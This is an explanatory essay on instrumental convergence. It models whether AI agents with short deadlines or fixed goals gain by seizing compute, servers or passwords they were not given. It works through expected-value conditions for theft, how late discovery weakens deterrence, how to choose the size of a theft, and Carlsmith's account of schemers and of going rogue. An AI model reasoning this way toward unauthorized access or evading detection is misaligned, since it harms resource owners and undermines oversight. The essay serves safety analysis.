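# Instrumental resource acquisition by agents with short deadlines or bounded goals

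## Resources, deadlines and limited goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for an election campaign both want money, and an observer could predict this without knowing which goal each person had. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence apply the same reasoning to AI systems whose final goals nobody knows in detail. They worry that such systems would take computing power, money and influence because these are useful for almost any goal.

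The best-known illustrations of instrumental resource acquisition involve an agent with unlimited time and a goal it can never fully satisfy. Much of the work people now give to AI agents is more limited, such as fixing a bug by tonight, booking a flight or answering one question. The words "short-term" and "modest" cover several different kinds of limit, and whether the argument for resource acquisition still applies depends on which kind the agent has.

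### The original arguments

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example is a chess robot. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal. An agent built only to play chess has no reason of its own to avoid harming others to get them. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), makes the example more concrete. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

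Omohundro also wrote that a system will prefer to get resources sooner, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them. Both reasons assume that the agent will have time to use what it gets. The chess robot has that time because its goal is to win as many games as possible, with no limit on the number of games and no deadline.

Later authors usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

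Bostrom attached conditions to his claims about resource acquisition that summaries of the thesis tend to omit. His strongest claim, that an extremely wide range of goals would give reason for unlimited acquisition, concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Such an agent would have technology mature enough to turn raw matter and energy into nearly anything, and it could spread through space using little more than the resources needed for one self-copying probe. When getting more takes almost no resources, even a marginal benefit justifies it. Bostrom noted that an agent without that technology may often find that spending its resources to get more isn't worthwhile. The same may hold for an agent among competitors of similar power, who may already have taken whatever was within reach. He added that the strategic considerations among powerful agents were not yet well understood.

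His paper also makes assumptions about time, though less explicitly. The argument for self-preservation starts by assuming a final goal that extends some way into the future. The argument for acquiring resources doesn't state this assumption, but its main example is colonizing the universe, which would take far longer than any task with a short deadline.

### What counts as a resource

The resources that matter to an AI agent working on a company's servers include computing power, money, access and influence. Computing power, or compute, lets the agent reason for longer or run more copies of itself. Money buys goods and labor. Access means the passwords, permissions and network connections that let it act where it otherwise could not. Influence is the ability to get people or other AI systems to do things that serve its goals.

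All of these resources figure in an argument about agents with unknown goals because they are flexible. Money can buy anything on sale, so an agent can want it before it knows which obstacle it will meet, whereas a crate of chess clocks is useful to very few agents. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a strong form of the claim, that more matter and energy would probably help an AI achieve whatever goal it has.

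However, a flexible resource does nothing for the goal until the agent converts it into something else, and the time this takes varies widely. A program can put a spare processor to work within seconds, whereas an official's goodwill may take months to yield anything. This difference should matter far more to an agent in a hurry than to a patient one.

"Would probably help" also doesn't specify how much. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, and that agents will pursue them. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity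 requires a third claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to cause this. Thorstad finds that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence do not establish this third claim.

His bank example depends on scruples, which an AI may or may not have. But even an agent with no scruples can find a resource useful and still not worth taking. If stolen compute would improve its result only slightly, and the theft carries some risk of discovery and shutdown, leaving the compute alone is the better plan. Limits on an agent's goal matter because they can reduce the benefit of taking more resources.

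### Four kinds of limit

A deadline is the time by which a task must be done, and a horizon of concern is the time after which an agent no longer cares what happens. The two can differ, though people easily infer one from the other because they can coincide for an agent that wants only to finish its task on time. For example, a coding agent might have to deliver a repair by midnight and also want its developer to keep using it next year. A password it picks up tonight may be worthless for the repair but still worth having in March. Another agent might contribute one day's work at a time to a year-long engineering project and care only about today's score. That agent has no interest in anything that pays off tomorrow, even though the project's deadline is distant.

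Gradual discounting is a softer limit than a horizon of concern, after which rewards count for nothing. The agent multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it must wait. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one day, a reward a month away counts for about 74 percent of the same reward today, and a reward a year away for less than 3 percent. The weight never reaches zero, so a large enough reward can make up for any finite wait.

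Bostrom pointed out that an agent discounting the future at a constant rate need not stop expanding, even when further gains are very distant. The yield of a space probe launched a hundred million years from now is worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources needed to launch it, because the wait until launch discounts both by the same factor. Discounting penalizes the delay between an investment and its return. At γ = 0.99 per day, an investment that returns double is worth making only if the return arrives within 68 days. Bostrom therefore counts a very high discount rate among the reasons why even an unrivaled superintelligence might leave some technology undeveloped.

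The remaining limit is on quantity. An agent can fully meet a fixed-target goal, such as making five paperclips, after which more of the same adds nothing. With an open-ended goal, more is always better. An agent with no deadline and no discounting might still want only one paperclip. Once it has that paperclip, more steel wire has no direct use.

Writers who expect AI systems to seek unlimited resources usually have open-ended goals in mind, and some say so explicitly. *Instrumental Convergence*, on If Anyone Builds It, attributes a superintelligence's wish not to share the universe to preferences that no amount of resources could satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources, partly because an AI that already has what it wants gains less by overpowering them. Bostrom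 pointed out that even an agent with a fixed target, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep gathering resources to count and recount the paperclips, provided the gathering had no relevant downside.

### Time and quantity together

Deadlines, horizons and discounting limit an agent in time, and a fixed target limits it in quantity. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training as a way to gain power later, compares two models that differ in both respects. One has the task "maximize the total paperclips across all time and space", and the other must "create between three and five paperclips before 5 pm EST today". Carlsmith expects much less ambition from the second, because it can more easily get over 99 percent of the available utility (the value of the outcome by the model's own standard) without any destructive grab for power. If pliers and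 some wire give it a 99.5 percent chance of success, controlling the world's steel industry could add at most half a percentage point.

Carlsmith says the comparison holds especially for a model that is not arbitrarily powerful, because with enough optimization, even a goal such as solving one math problem correctly can lead an AI to use enormous amounts of compute to check its answer.

The two tasks differ in both time and quantity, so we cannot tell which difference matters by comparing them alone. Considering the other two combinations of time and quantity helps separate their effects.

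| | Only paperclips made before 5 pm count | Paperclips count whenever they are made |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five are enough | Carlsmith's modest task: pliers and wire nearly always suffice | A patient agent with a small want: it can wait out a shortage of wire |
| More is always better | A hurried maximizer: it has a use for every machine it can reach this afternoon, and none for a factory that opens tomorrow | Carlsmith's maximizer: it has a use for anything it can get, even if the payoff takes centuries |

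A maximizer with a 5 pm deadline may still have reason to acquire resources. The deadline rules out slow projects, but a machine that the agent can take at noon and run until five is still valuable. An agent with a small goal and no deadline poses a milder version of the problem, since it has unlimited time to consider whether its paperclips are safe.

A deadline rules out resources that an agent cannot both acquire and use in the time that remains. Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world does not help this AI if the takeover lasts longer than that. The takeover would also have to leave enough time for the AI to use its new power to get the coffee. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to be too slow for an impatient agent. Borrowing a nearby idle server might easily be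 fast enough.

### Episodes and reward

A common way of training AI could produce agents with horizons of only a few hours or days. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring process gives the attempt a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. An episode is the stretch of an AI's actions that the process rewards together, perhaps one game or one programming job. Carlsmith defines it as roughly the span of time over which training actively pressures the model to optimize, and where that span ends is open to dispute. If a model gives up some reward now for an advantage after the episode is over, its score includes the loss but not the gain, so training pushes against the goal that led to the sacrifice. Over many episodes, this pressure might produce an on-episode reward seeker, which is an AI that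 cares only about its reward in the current episode.

Training might also produce a model with long-range goals that understands how its developers are training it and deliberately earns high rewards in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. He estimated a probability of about 25 percent that standard training on long, realistic tasks would produce one, given a model that is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat better than human-level. During training, a schemer can look like a reward seeker, although only the schemer has goals for the distant future.

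Carlsmith imagines that any AI takeover, or any seizure of the process that assigns rewards, is at least six months away. If a reward seeker really does care only about reward within its episode, and the episode lasts less than six months, it has no incentive to join in. It would instead have an incentive to expose other AIs' takeover plans if doing so could earn it reward. However, it would try to seize the reward process if it had an opportunity to do so within the episode, and the time limit is less reassuring as episodes grow longer.

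An episode's length limits how long an AI has to earn reward, while the scoring rule determines how much it can earn. A pass-fail coding test has a fixed target, but a trading exercise scored by profit has no maximum score. Two reward seekers with equally short episodes could therefore have very different uses for a stolen server.

Suppose an agent's goal is due within days, or a small amount of resources would fully achieve it. Does the agent still have reason to take computing power, money or influence that nobody gave it? Does the answer change if it can seize them at once instead of building them up slowly?

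## Growing resources slowly and taking them quickly

Extra resources can't make an agent's best plan worse if acquiring them has no downside, since the agent can ignore them and do what it would have done anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this as a short theorem, restricted to cases where the agent's old options remain available and are no worse than before. In practice, acquiring resources may take time or provoke other people into responses that make the resources less valuable. Whether an agent with a deadline should acquire more resources therefore depends on how it would get them.

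Compounding means growing resources by reinvesting what they yield, as when a shopkeeper spends each month's profit on more stock. Seizure means taking a large amount of resources at once without permission, with some risk of failure or later penalty. A deadline should discourage compounding much more than seizure, because the drawback of compounding is mostly that it takes time, while the drawback of seizure is mostly risk. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how large the difference can be, though it covers only an agent with an open-ended goal.

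### Investing before a deadline

Suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible before time T and cares about nothing afterward. It starts with some machines, which are worth nothing to it after T, and R is the number it has at any given time. Each machine can either make one paperclip per day or build new machines at a rate of r per day. If the agent assigns a share u of its machines to building and the rest to making paperclips, its stock of machines grows by u·r·R per day and it makes (1 − u)·R paperclips per day.

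To find the best plan, we can ask what one machine should do when d days remain. A day of making paperclips yields one unit. A day of building yields r new machines, each of which can make paperclips for roughly d days, so it yields about r·d units. (The approximation becomes exact if we consider a very short stretch of work instead of a day.) Building is better when r·d is greater than 1, that is, when more than 1/r days remain. With much more time than that, building is better still, because the new machines can also build. The number of machines the agent already has doesn't affect the comparison, so it should use all of them to build while more than 1/r days remain, and then use all of them to make paperclips.

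The payback time, 1/r, is how long an investment takes to return the resources put into it. An agent whose deadline is shorter than the payback time makes R·T units. With a longer deadline, its stock grows for T − 1/r days and then produces for 1/r days, for a total of R·(1/r)·e^(rT − 1) units.

At a growth rate of 10 percent a day, the payback time is 10 days, so an agent with a 7-day deadline should never build more machines. It makes 7 units per starting machine without building, but would make only 6.1 if it spent the first two days building. An agent with 14 days should build for the first four days, but this only raises its total from 14 units to 14.9. An agent with 30 days should build for the first 20 days, which raises its total from 30 units to 73.9.

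Biologists derived this rule to explain when plants flower. *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time* (Cohen, 1971) models a plant that can use the products of photosynthesis to grow or to make seeds before the season ends. The plant produces the most seed by putting everything into growth and then switching completely to seeds. In the simplest version, the switch comes one payback time before the end of the season. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) uses a version in which the growth rate changes with the weather, and the plant should flower when its growth rate, added up over the remaining days, equals 1. That sum is the amount of seed that one more unit of leaf and stem would contribute by the end of the season.

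The lecture notes *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* derive the same rule for a wasp colony, which should raise only workers at first and only queens and males later. According to the notes, real colonies follow this policy closely. In another example from the notes, a company fishes a lake and counts only one year's profit. The fish population grows by at most 5 percent a year, and the company does best by fishing at full capacity from the first day. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a model from AI safety research, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent allocates resources across regions and each allocation determines what new resources it has at the next step.

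### What lengthens or shortens the payback time

In the wasp model, some workers die, which makes each new worker less valuable, so the colony switches earlier to producing queens. The same happens if the paperclip machines break down. If the agent loses a fraction μ of its machines each day, the payback time becomes −(1/μ)·ln(1 − μ/r). At 10 percent growth and 5 percent losses, the payback time is 13.9 days instead of 10.

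The formula also applies to an agent that faces a constant shutdown risk at rate μ or discounts later output at that rate, because both reduce a new machine's expected contribution. Once μ reaches r, investing is never worthwhile, however distant the deadline. With 10 percent growth, this happens at a daily discount factor γ of about 0.90. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon can therefore have as little reason to invest as one with a short deadline.

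Resources that hold their resale value, by contrast, are worth accumulating on shorter deadlines than those nobody else will buy. Cohen's plant can move some of its leaf material into its seeds at the end of the season, and the more it can recover, the later it should stop growing. Similarly, if the agent could exchange each machine for four days' worth of its output at the deadline, the machine's payback time would fall from 10 days to 6, and an agent with a week would have reason to invest briefly.

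An agent may also not know exactly when its task will end. Cohen found that a plant facing seasons of random length should switch gradually. But *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants* (Amir and Cohen, 1990) found that a sharp switch is still best in a varying environment if the plant maximizes its expected yield, as the paperclip agent does. In simulations of insect colonies, *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* found that moderate uncertainty favored a sharp but earlier switch. A gradual switch was better only when season lengths varied so much that a colony risked ending the year with no offspring.

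Growth of 10 percent a day is very fast for a business. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave AI agents a simulated software company with $1 million in cash and no customers, and scored them on their cash after 500 simulated days. Spending on advertising and research reduced cash at once, but the resulting revenue could take weeks to arrive. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million. Its cash grew by an average of about 0.5 percent a day, which implies a payback time of nearly 200 days. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that the most anyone could earn is $2.2 billion, and even that implies a payback time of about 65 days. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with.

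These averages cover a whole company, and some investments are recouped far sooner. Suppose a coding agent with eight hours to work spends 20 minutes writing a script that doubles its speed. After another 20 minutes of work, the agent has made up the time spent writing it. So a short deadline removes the reason only for investments that take longer to recoup than the time available, which for a business may be nearly all of them.

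### Taking resources at once

Now suppose the agent can try to seize more machines. The attempt takes s days, and the agent produces nothing during that time. The attempt succeeds with probability p and multiplies the agent's stock by m. Otherwise, the agent loses everything. If the agent spends all the remaining time producing, its expected output per starting machine is p·m·(T − s).

The agent should compare this with its best permitted option, meaning the best it can do for its goal without taking anything it was not given. If the deadline is shorter than the payback time, the best permitted option is to produce from the start, which yields T. Seizure therefore pays when

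p·m·(T − s) > T.

Suppose the attempt takes one day, has a 50 percent chance of success and multiplies the stock by 10. The condition becomes 5·(T − 1) > T, so the attempt is worthwhile for any deadline longer than 1.25 days. With a week left, an agent that had no reason to spend even an hour building machines can expect 30 units if it attempts seizure, instead of 7 if it doesn't.

If p·m is 1 or less, seizure is never worthwhile. If p·m is greater than 1, seizure is worthwhile when the deadline is longer than s·p·m/(p·m − 1), which is only slightly more than s, the time the seizure takes, when p·m is large. The deadline's length matters relative to the time the theft takes, so a one-hour deadline leaves room for a ten-minute theft.

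An agent that maximizes expected output will also accept poor odds. With a week to go and a possible tenfold gain, it should attempt the seizure if the chance of success is above about 12 percent, even though failure would leave it with nothing. A person in the same position might well prefer the certain 7 units, and so might an agent that needed no more than 7, since the attempt would risk a goal it could already meet.

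### When the penalty comes after the deadline

So far, a successful agent has kept what it took. Suppose someone discovers the theft on day 10 and the agent loses all its machines, including the ones it started with, but keeps the paperclips it has already made. A seizure that takes one day leaves nine days of production, so the agent's expected output can't exceed 45 units. The table compares the options for several deadlines, assuming that the agent only makes paperclips after a seizure.

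| Days until the deadline | Best output without seizure | Expected output if nobody discovers the seizure | Expected output if someone discovers it on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 14 | 14.9 | 65 | 45 |
| 30 | 73.9 | 145 | 45 |
| 365 | at least 365 | 1,820 | 45 |

Discovery makes no difference to the agent with a week, because it comes three days after the deadline. The agent with a year would give up at least 365 units for an expected 45 if it seized the machines, so it leaves them alone. The figure of 365 assumes no reinvestment, since growth of 10 percent a day could hardly continue for a year. At 10 percent daily growth, seizure is attractive only to agents with deadlines between 1.25 and about 25 days. If agents can't reinvest, the upper limit rises to 45 days.

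The agent with a year ahead refrains from taking resources quickly because it has more to lose, though it is no more scrupulous than the other agent and faces the same odds. Strictly, this depends on how far ahead the agent cares about outcomes, so an agent with a deadline tonight that still cares about next year would count a loss on day 10.

Economists who study crime make a similar argument about people. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* notes that an offender usually gets the benefit of a crime well before any penalty, and that a discounted penalty deters less. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 per day would give a loss on day 10 less than 3 percent of its full weight. But the evidence that impatience leads people to crime is modest. *Value preference in forensic population*, a review of studies of convicted adults, found that they tend to choose smaller immediate rewards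 over larger delayed ones, but that this preference is only weakly associated with later offending.

In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared firmly restrained until the rules enforced a final turn. It then escalated decisively, in one game as far as strategic nuclear war. This change is consistent with the theoretical model, since a player has little reason to fear retaliation that would come after the last turn. But GPT-5.2 was also facing certain defeat in that game, which is itself a reason to gamble.

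The time to discovery matters as much as the deadline. Computer break-ins by human attackers give some idea of how long discovery can take. The security firm Mandiant found that the median intrusion it investigated in 2025 had gone undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false pretenses, the median was 122 days. If discovery came on day 122, even the agent with a year ahead would gain by seizing resources, provided it couldn't reinvest, since it could expect 605 units instead of 365. Deterring the agent with a week would require discovering the theft within about 2.4 days.

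Kutscher also writes that criminal attackers went for immediate impact, while spies tried to stay hidden as long as possible. The model would predict this if the criminals can get what they want before anyone stops them and the spies need continued access.

### Seizing and then compounding

A patient agent could both seize resources and grow them, though the comparison so far has treated these as alternatives. If nobody ever discovers the theft, the agent can spend one day seizing machines and then reinvest as before. Its expected output is then p·m·e^(−rs) times what it would have been without the seizure, or about 4.5 times with these numbers. This ratio is the same for any deadline that leaves time for reinvestment after the seizure. The seizure is worth about 16 days of growth but takes only one, so patience alone gives the agent no reason to refrain. It refrains only if it expects to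 lose what it has taken, or to suffer some other penalty, before its deadline.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, reached a similar conclusion about war. In their model, two sides could divide what they have peacefully and avoid the costs of fighting. But a side that does better today will also do better tomorrow, so the advantage from winning a war can compound. War therefore becomes more likely the more the future matters. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related prediction in a laboratory experiment and found that open conflict was more likely when the future mattered more.

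These results seem to contradict the case of the agent with a year ahead, but the two models make different assumptions about what happens after a successful seizure. In the paperclip model, somebody takes everything back on day 10, whereas in the war model the winner gains a lasting advantage over its opponent. A patient agent has most to lose from seizing resources if others would still be strong enough to penalize it, and most to gain if its success would prevent them from penalizing it.

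A distant deadline can also postpone a theft without preventing it, because a patient agent can wait. Suppose that discovery always comes ten days after a theft begins and that the opportunity stays open all year. An agent with a year ahead should then reinvest until day 355 before attempting the theft. With ten days left, it is in the same position as an agent with a short deadline, because the penalty would arrive too late to matter. Even without reinvesting, it would do better to steal near the end than to work honestly until the last day.

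The result assumes that a seizure multiplies whatever the agent already has. But many real opportunities have a fixed size, such as one poorly guarded group of servers. An agent with one machine might risk it to gain nine more, but once it has a thousand, it would be foolish to risk them all for nine. Growth can therefore make an agent more cautious, provided the possible gain doesn't grow at the same rate.

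### Failure, resistance and setup time

It is harsh to assume that an agent loses everything when it fails. An agent that tries a wrong password may lose only the time it spent. If a failed attempt left the starting machines intact, an agent with a week left should attempt the tenfold seizure if its chance of success is above about 2 percent, compared with 12 percent if failure would lose it everything. Penalties for failed attempts may therefore deter a hurried agent more than a moderate improvement in security would, as long as the penalties take effect before its deadline.

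The chance of success is also fixed in the model, although the owners of the resources will resist. They can revoke access, shut down the machines or take back what they lost, and a large theft is easier to notice than a small one. An agent would therefore look for the size of theft with the highest p·m, so resistance may lead it to steal less but not to stop stealing. If taking ten times its stock had a 5 percent chance of success and doubling the stock had a 90 percent chance, it should choose the smaller theft. With a week to go, it could then expect 10.8 units instead of 7.

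The all-or-nothing answers come partly from assuming that every unit of output is worth the same. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* explains that a complete switch from growth to reproduction is always best when the trade-off between them is linear. *A Brief Introduction to Optimal Control* (Kohn 2009) considers a person with a known lifespan who lives on savings that earn interest and values each additional dollar of spending less than the one before. That person does best by spreading spending over the whole period instead of saving everything for a final burst.

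Diminishing returns also make seizure less attractive. If the value of output is its square root, a 50 percent chance of 60 units is worth only about 46 percent more than a certain 7 units, compared with more than four times as much when value is proportional to output. Seizure is still the better choice with these numbers, but if its chance of success were 30 percent, the agent should prefer its 7 units.

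In the model, stolen resources are productive immediately. In practice, an agent that takes over a server may first have to install software and move data. If this setup takes c days, the condition for seizure becomes p·m·(T − s − c) > T. With the original numbers and a week to go, theft and setup together must take less than 5.6 days. After a one-day theft, four days of setup would leave an expected output of 10 units, compared with 7 without the theft, but five days of setup would leave only 5. Whether real seizures can be that fast is an empirical question.

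## The argument that a goal due in days can favor seizure

In the paperclip model, an agent with a week left had no reason to build machines but good reason to steal them. That result rested on invented numbers, including a tenfold gain and a theft that takes one day. To conclude that a real agent with a goal due in days has reason to seize resources, we would have to defend five claims about it:

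1. More resources would improve its result by the deadline.
2. It can take them in time.
3. It can put them to use in the time that remains.
4. Seizure beats its best permitted option, counting the chance of failure.
5. Penalties that arrive after its horizon of concern carry no weight with it.

Together these claims are enough, and none of them requires the agent to care about next year.

The argument assumes a certain kind of agent. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet before instrumental convergence gives it a reason to go rogue, meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. It must be able to compare plans and choose among them, its behavior in the case at hand must come from that planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also care at least a little about what its actions bring about, and at least one plan it considers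 must involve going rogue. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet most of these conditions, if only weakly, but he finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue plans.

An AI may fail to consider theft because it would have rejected the idea anyway, like an employee who has never thought about embezzling and wouldn't do it. It may also miss an idea it would have liked, and Carlsmith compares this kind of AI to a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbor. A deadline probably makes this oversight more likely, because looking for plans takes time. An agent with ten minutes is unlikely to search for servers to steal, but it may well notice a password in a file it had to open for its task.

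### When more resources would help

An extra resource improves a result only if a shortage of it is limiting the result. Suppose an agent has eight hours to find the best settings for a program, and testing one setting occupies a machine for a minute. One machine can test 480 settings in that time, and twenty can test 9,600, so the agent has an obvious use for other people's machines. An agent that has to find out why one customer's invoice is wrong needs to read a few records carefully, and a thousand extra processors would make little difference.

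Many jobs combine both kinds of work. If half of an eight-hour job must be done one step at a time, adding machines cannot shorten the job to less than four hours.

More resources would help with some short tasks but not others, and we can't tell which from the deadline. They are most likely to help with open-ended goals that depend on a large search, such as tuning a program or training a model, and least likely to help an agent that can already meet a fixed target with what it has.

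### Time to take resources and use them

Like the AI that had five minutes to fetch coffee, an agent may have too little time to take resources and then use them. Carlsmith treats having time for both as a single condition, which he calls an adequate time horizon. His example is an AI that has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes. Extra computing power would help in principle, but the AI might not have time to get it by hacking. The dangerous agents he has in mind look more than a month ahead.

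Carlsmith's earlier case of a takeover at least six months away applies the same reasoning to a much larger prize. An AI that cares only about a one-week episode gains nothing by joining that takeover. But a week is about a thousand times as long as the coding task, and it may be plenty of time to break into one server.

Counting an agent's actions can be more informative than counting hours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AIs, including reward seekers, that want to do well by whatever standard their training selects for. An AI that receives its reward after building a single training environment for other models is unlikely to have permanently disempowered humanity by then, because doing so would take too many actions. An AI that regards its whole deployment as one episode can take many more actions.

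An episode can be shorter or longer than one conversation or job. When developers reward an AI separately for checking its own work, the checking is a different episode from the work, even if it follows immediately. Many jobs might also contribute to a single reward, which would make them one episode. The AI acts on its own belief about where the episode ends, so a developer who thinks of each job as a separate episode could underestimate how far ahead the AI is planning.

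Redwood Research also considers an AI with an even narrower concern. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens the action at step t according to its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. An AI might come to care only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the job, this makes no practical difference, because every action is working toward the same score. If rewards arrive along the way, the AI's actions at different steps can have conflicting aims. Redwood Research thinks it would be nearly impossible to take over the world with one action. That seems right, but a single command can start a program on somebody else's server.

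These objections would matter most if useful AI systems generally had short-term goals, and there is a reasonable case that they could. People can judge a bridge design, a proof or a program when they receive it, but a ten-year company strategy takes years to assess. Greater intelligence may also help less with long-range planning, because uncertainty accumulates until the best forecaster does little better than a rule of thumb. Long tasks are also hard to train on. If each step carries a 1 percent risk of a dead end, an AI completes 100 steps about 37 percent of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would rarely earn a reward to learn from.

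Carlsmith similarly sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that optimize over unlimited time, and he thinks people could get a great deal of useful work from AIs that look only a short way ahead. But he says some customers will want longer-term help, such as with growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

An AI that picks stocks for the highest possible return by next Friday has a short-term goal, but it could still benefit from stolen capital or another firm's computers this week. The argument that short-term goals make AI safer therefore applies better to slow, ambitious takeovers than to quick thefts.

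### Speed, copies and access

Whether a week is a short time depends on who is working. Suppose a seizure involves h hours of work for a human expert, plus w hours of waiting that nobody can speed up, such as the time until an employee next logs in. If n copies of an agent can divide the work evenly, and each works k times as fast as the expert, the seizure takes

w + h/(k·n) hours.

With 400 hours of work and 6 hours of waiting, one copy at human speed needs 406 hours, or about 17 days without a break. A copy that works ten times as fast needs 46 hours. Ten such copies need 10 hours, but a hundred still need 6.4 because the waiting time doesn't shrink.

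Existing access can save an agent as much time as speed can. If 350 of the 400 hours go into obtaining a password that the agent already has, a single copy working at ten times human speed finishes in 11 hours, almost as soon as ten copies without the password. Developers routinely give agents the passwords and permissions they need to do their jobs, and the agent in Carlsmith's example would not need to hack anything if its ten-minute task came with access to a large computing cluster. Extra copies are harder to get because they need processors to run on, so an agent short of computing power may have to steal some before it can copy itself.

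There are no good public measurements of k for break-ins, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes figures for the length of task that agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's results. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours.

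*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could handle software tasks about 12 hours long, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newer model properly. By September, the tests gave no reliable figures above 16 hours because the best models succeeded at nearly all the long tasks available, according to *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (Ballerano, 2026). Anthropic described its newer Claude Fable 5.1 as able to program on its own for days. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

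Ballerano stresses that these hours measure human work, not the machine's running time. An agent that works faster than a person could complete a 16-hour task well within a working day. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagines a more advanced model, Alex, that can write hundreds of lines of code or read thousands of pages in a few minutes. The company that trained Alex runs hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of it. A three-day deadline would leave Alex time for projects that take a human team years, provided the work didn't involve much waiting.

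Benchmarks may overstate what agents can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that agents doing it complete much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that agents completed 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam suspects that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to grade the answers.

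Breaking into a defended system is probably messy in Naam's sense, because its owner may change the defenses during the attempt. But an agent can tell at once whether a password works, and such quick feedback is one reason benchmark tasks are easier than ordinary work. A 50 percent success rate may also be too low for an agent that loses a lot by failing. The evidence makes it plausible that current agents could take and use a modest amount of computing power within a few days, particularly if they already have some access. It gives much less support to the idea that they could take over a company in that time, let alone a country.

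### Weighing the attempt against honest work

Even if an agent has time to seize resources, doing so may not be its best plan. Carlsmith thinks that arguments about instrumental convergence often neglect this comparison, including some of his own earlier work. His framework compares the best rogue option with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue. Four attitudes determine which one the AI prefers:

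- Satisfaction is how good the AI finds the option of not going rogue.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith illustrates these factors with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has about an even chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million, given that she would have to leave the country and live under another name. Her inhibition includes any reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion depends largely on what would happen if the police caught her.

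The same comparison applies to an agent with a short deadline. Suppose an agent has eight hours to make a company's search program faster, and its score rises with every improvement. It expects to score 60 by honest work. It has also found a password for another team's idle servers, which it has no permission to use. With the servers it would score 80, but there is a 30 percent chance that someone notices and stops its work early, leaving it with 20. Its expected score from the attempt is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62. That is only two points better than honest work, so even a mild inhibition about using the password would be enough to stop the agent from using it.

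Small changes to the situation can reverse the decision or make it much easier:

| Situation | Expected score from honest work | Expected score from the attempt, before any inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours left and honest work going well | 60 | 62 |
| Password found late, so that the servers could raise the score only to 65 | 60 | 51.5 |
| Honest work going badly for lack of computing power | 25 | 62 |
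| Agent also cares about next month's work | 60 | 42.5 |

In the last case, the agent values next month's work at 30 points and will lose it if anyone learns of the attempt. Someone will certainly learn of a failed attempt, and there is an even chance that someone will learn of a successful one. This risk lowers the attempt's expected value by 19.5 points.

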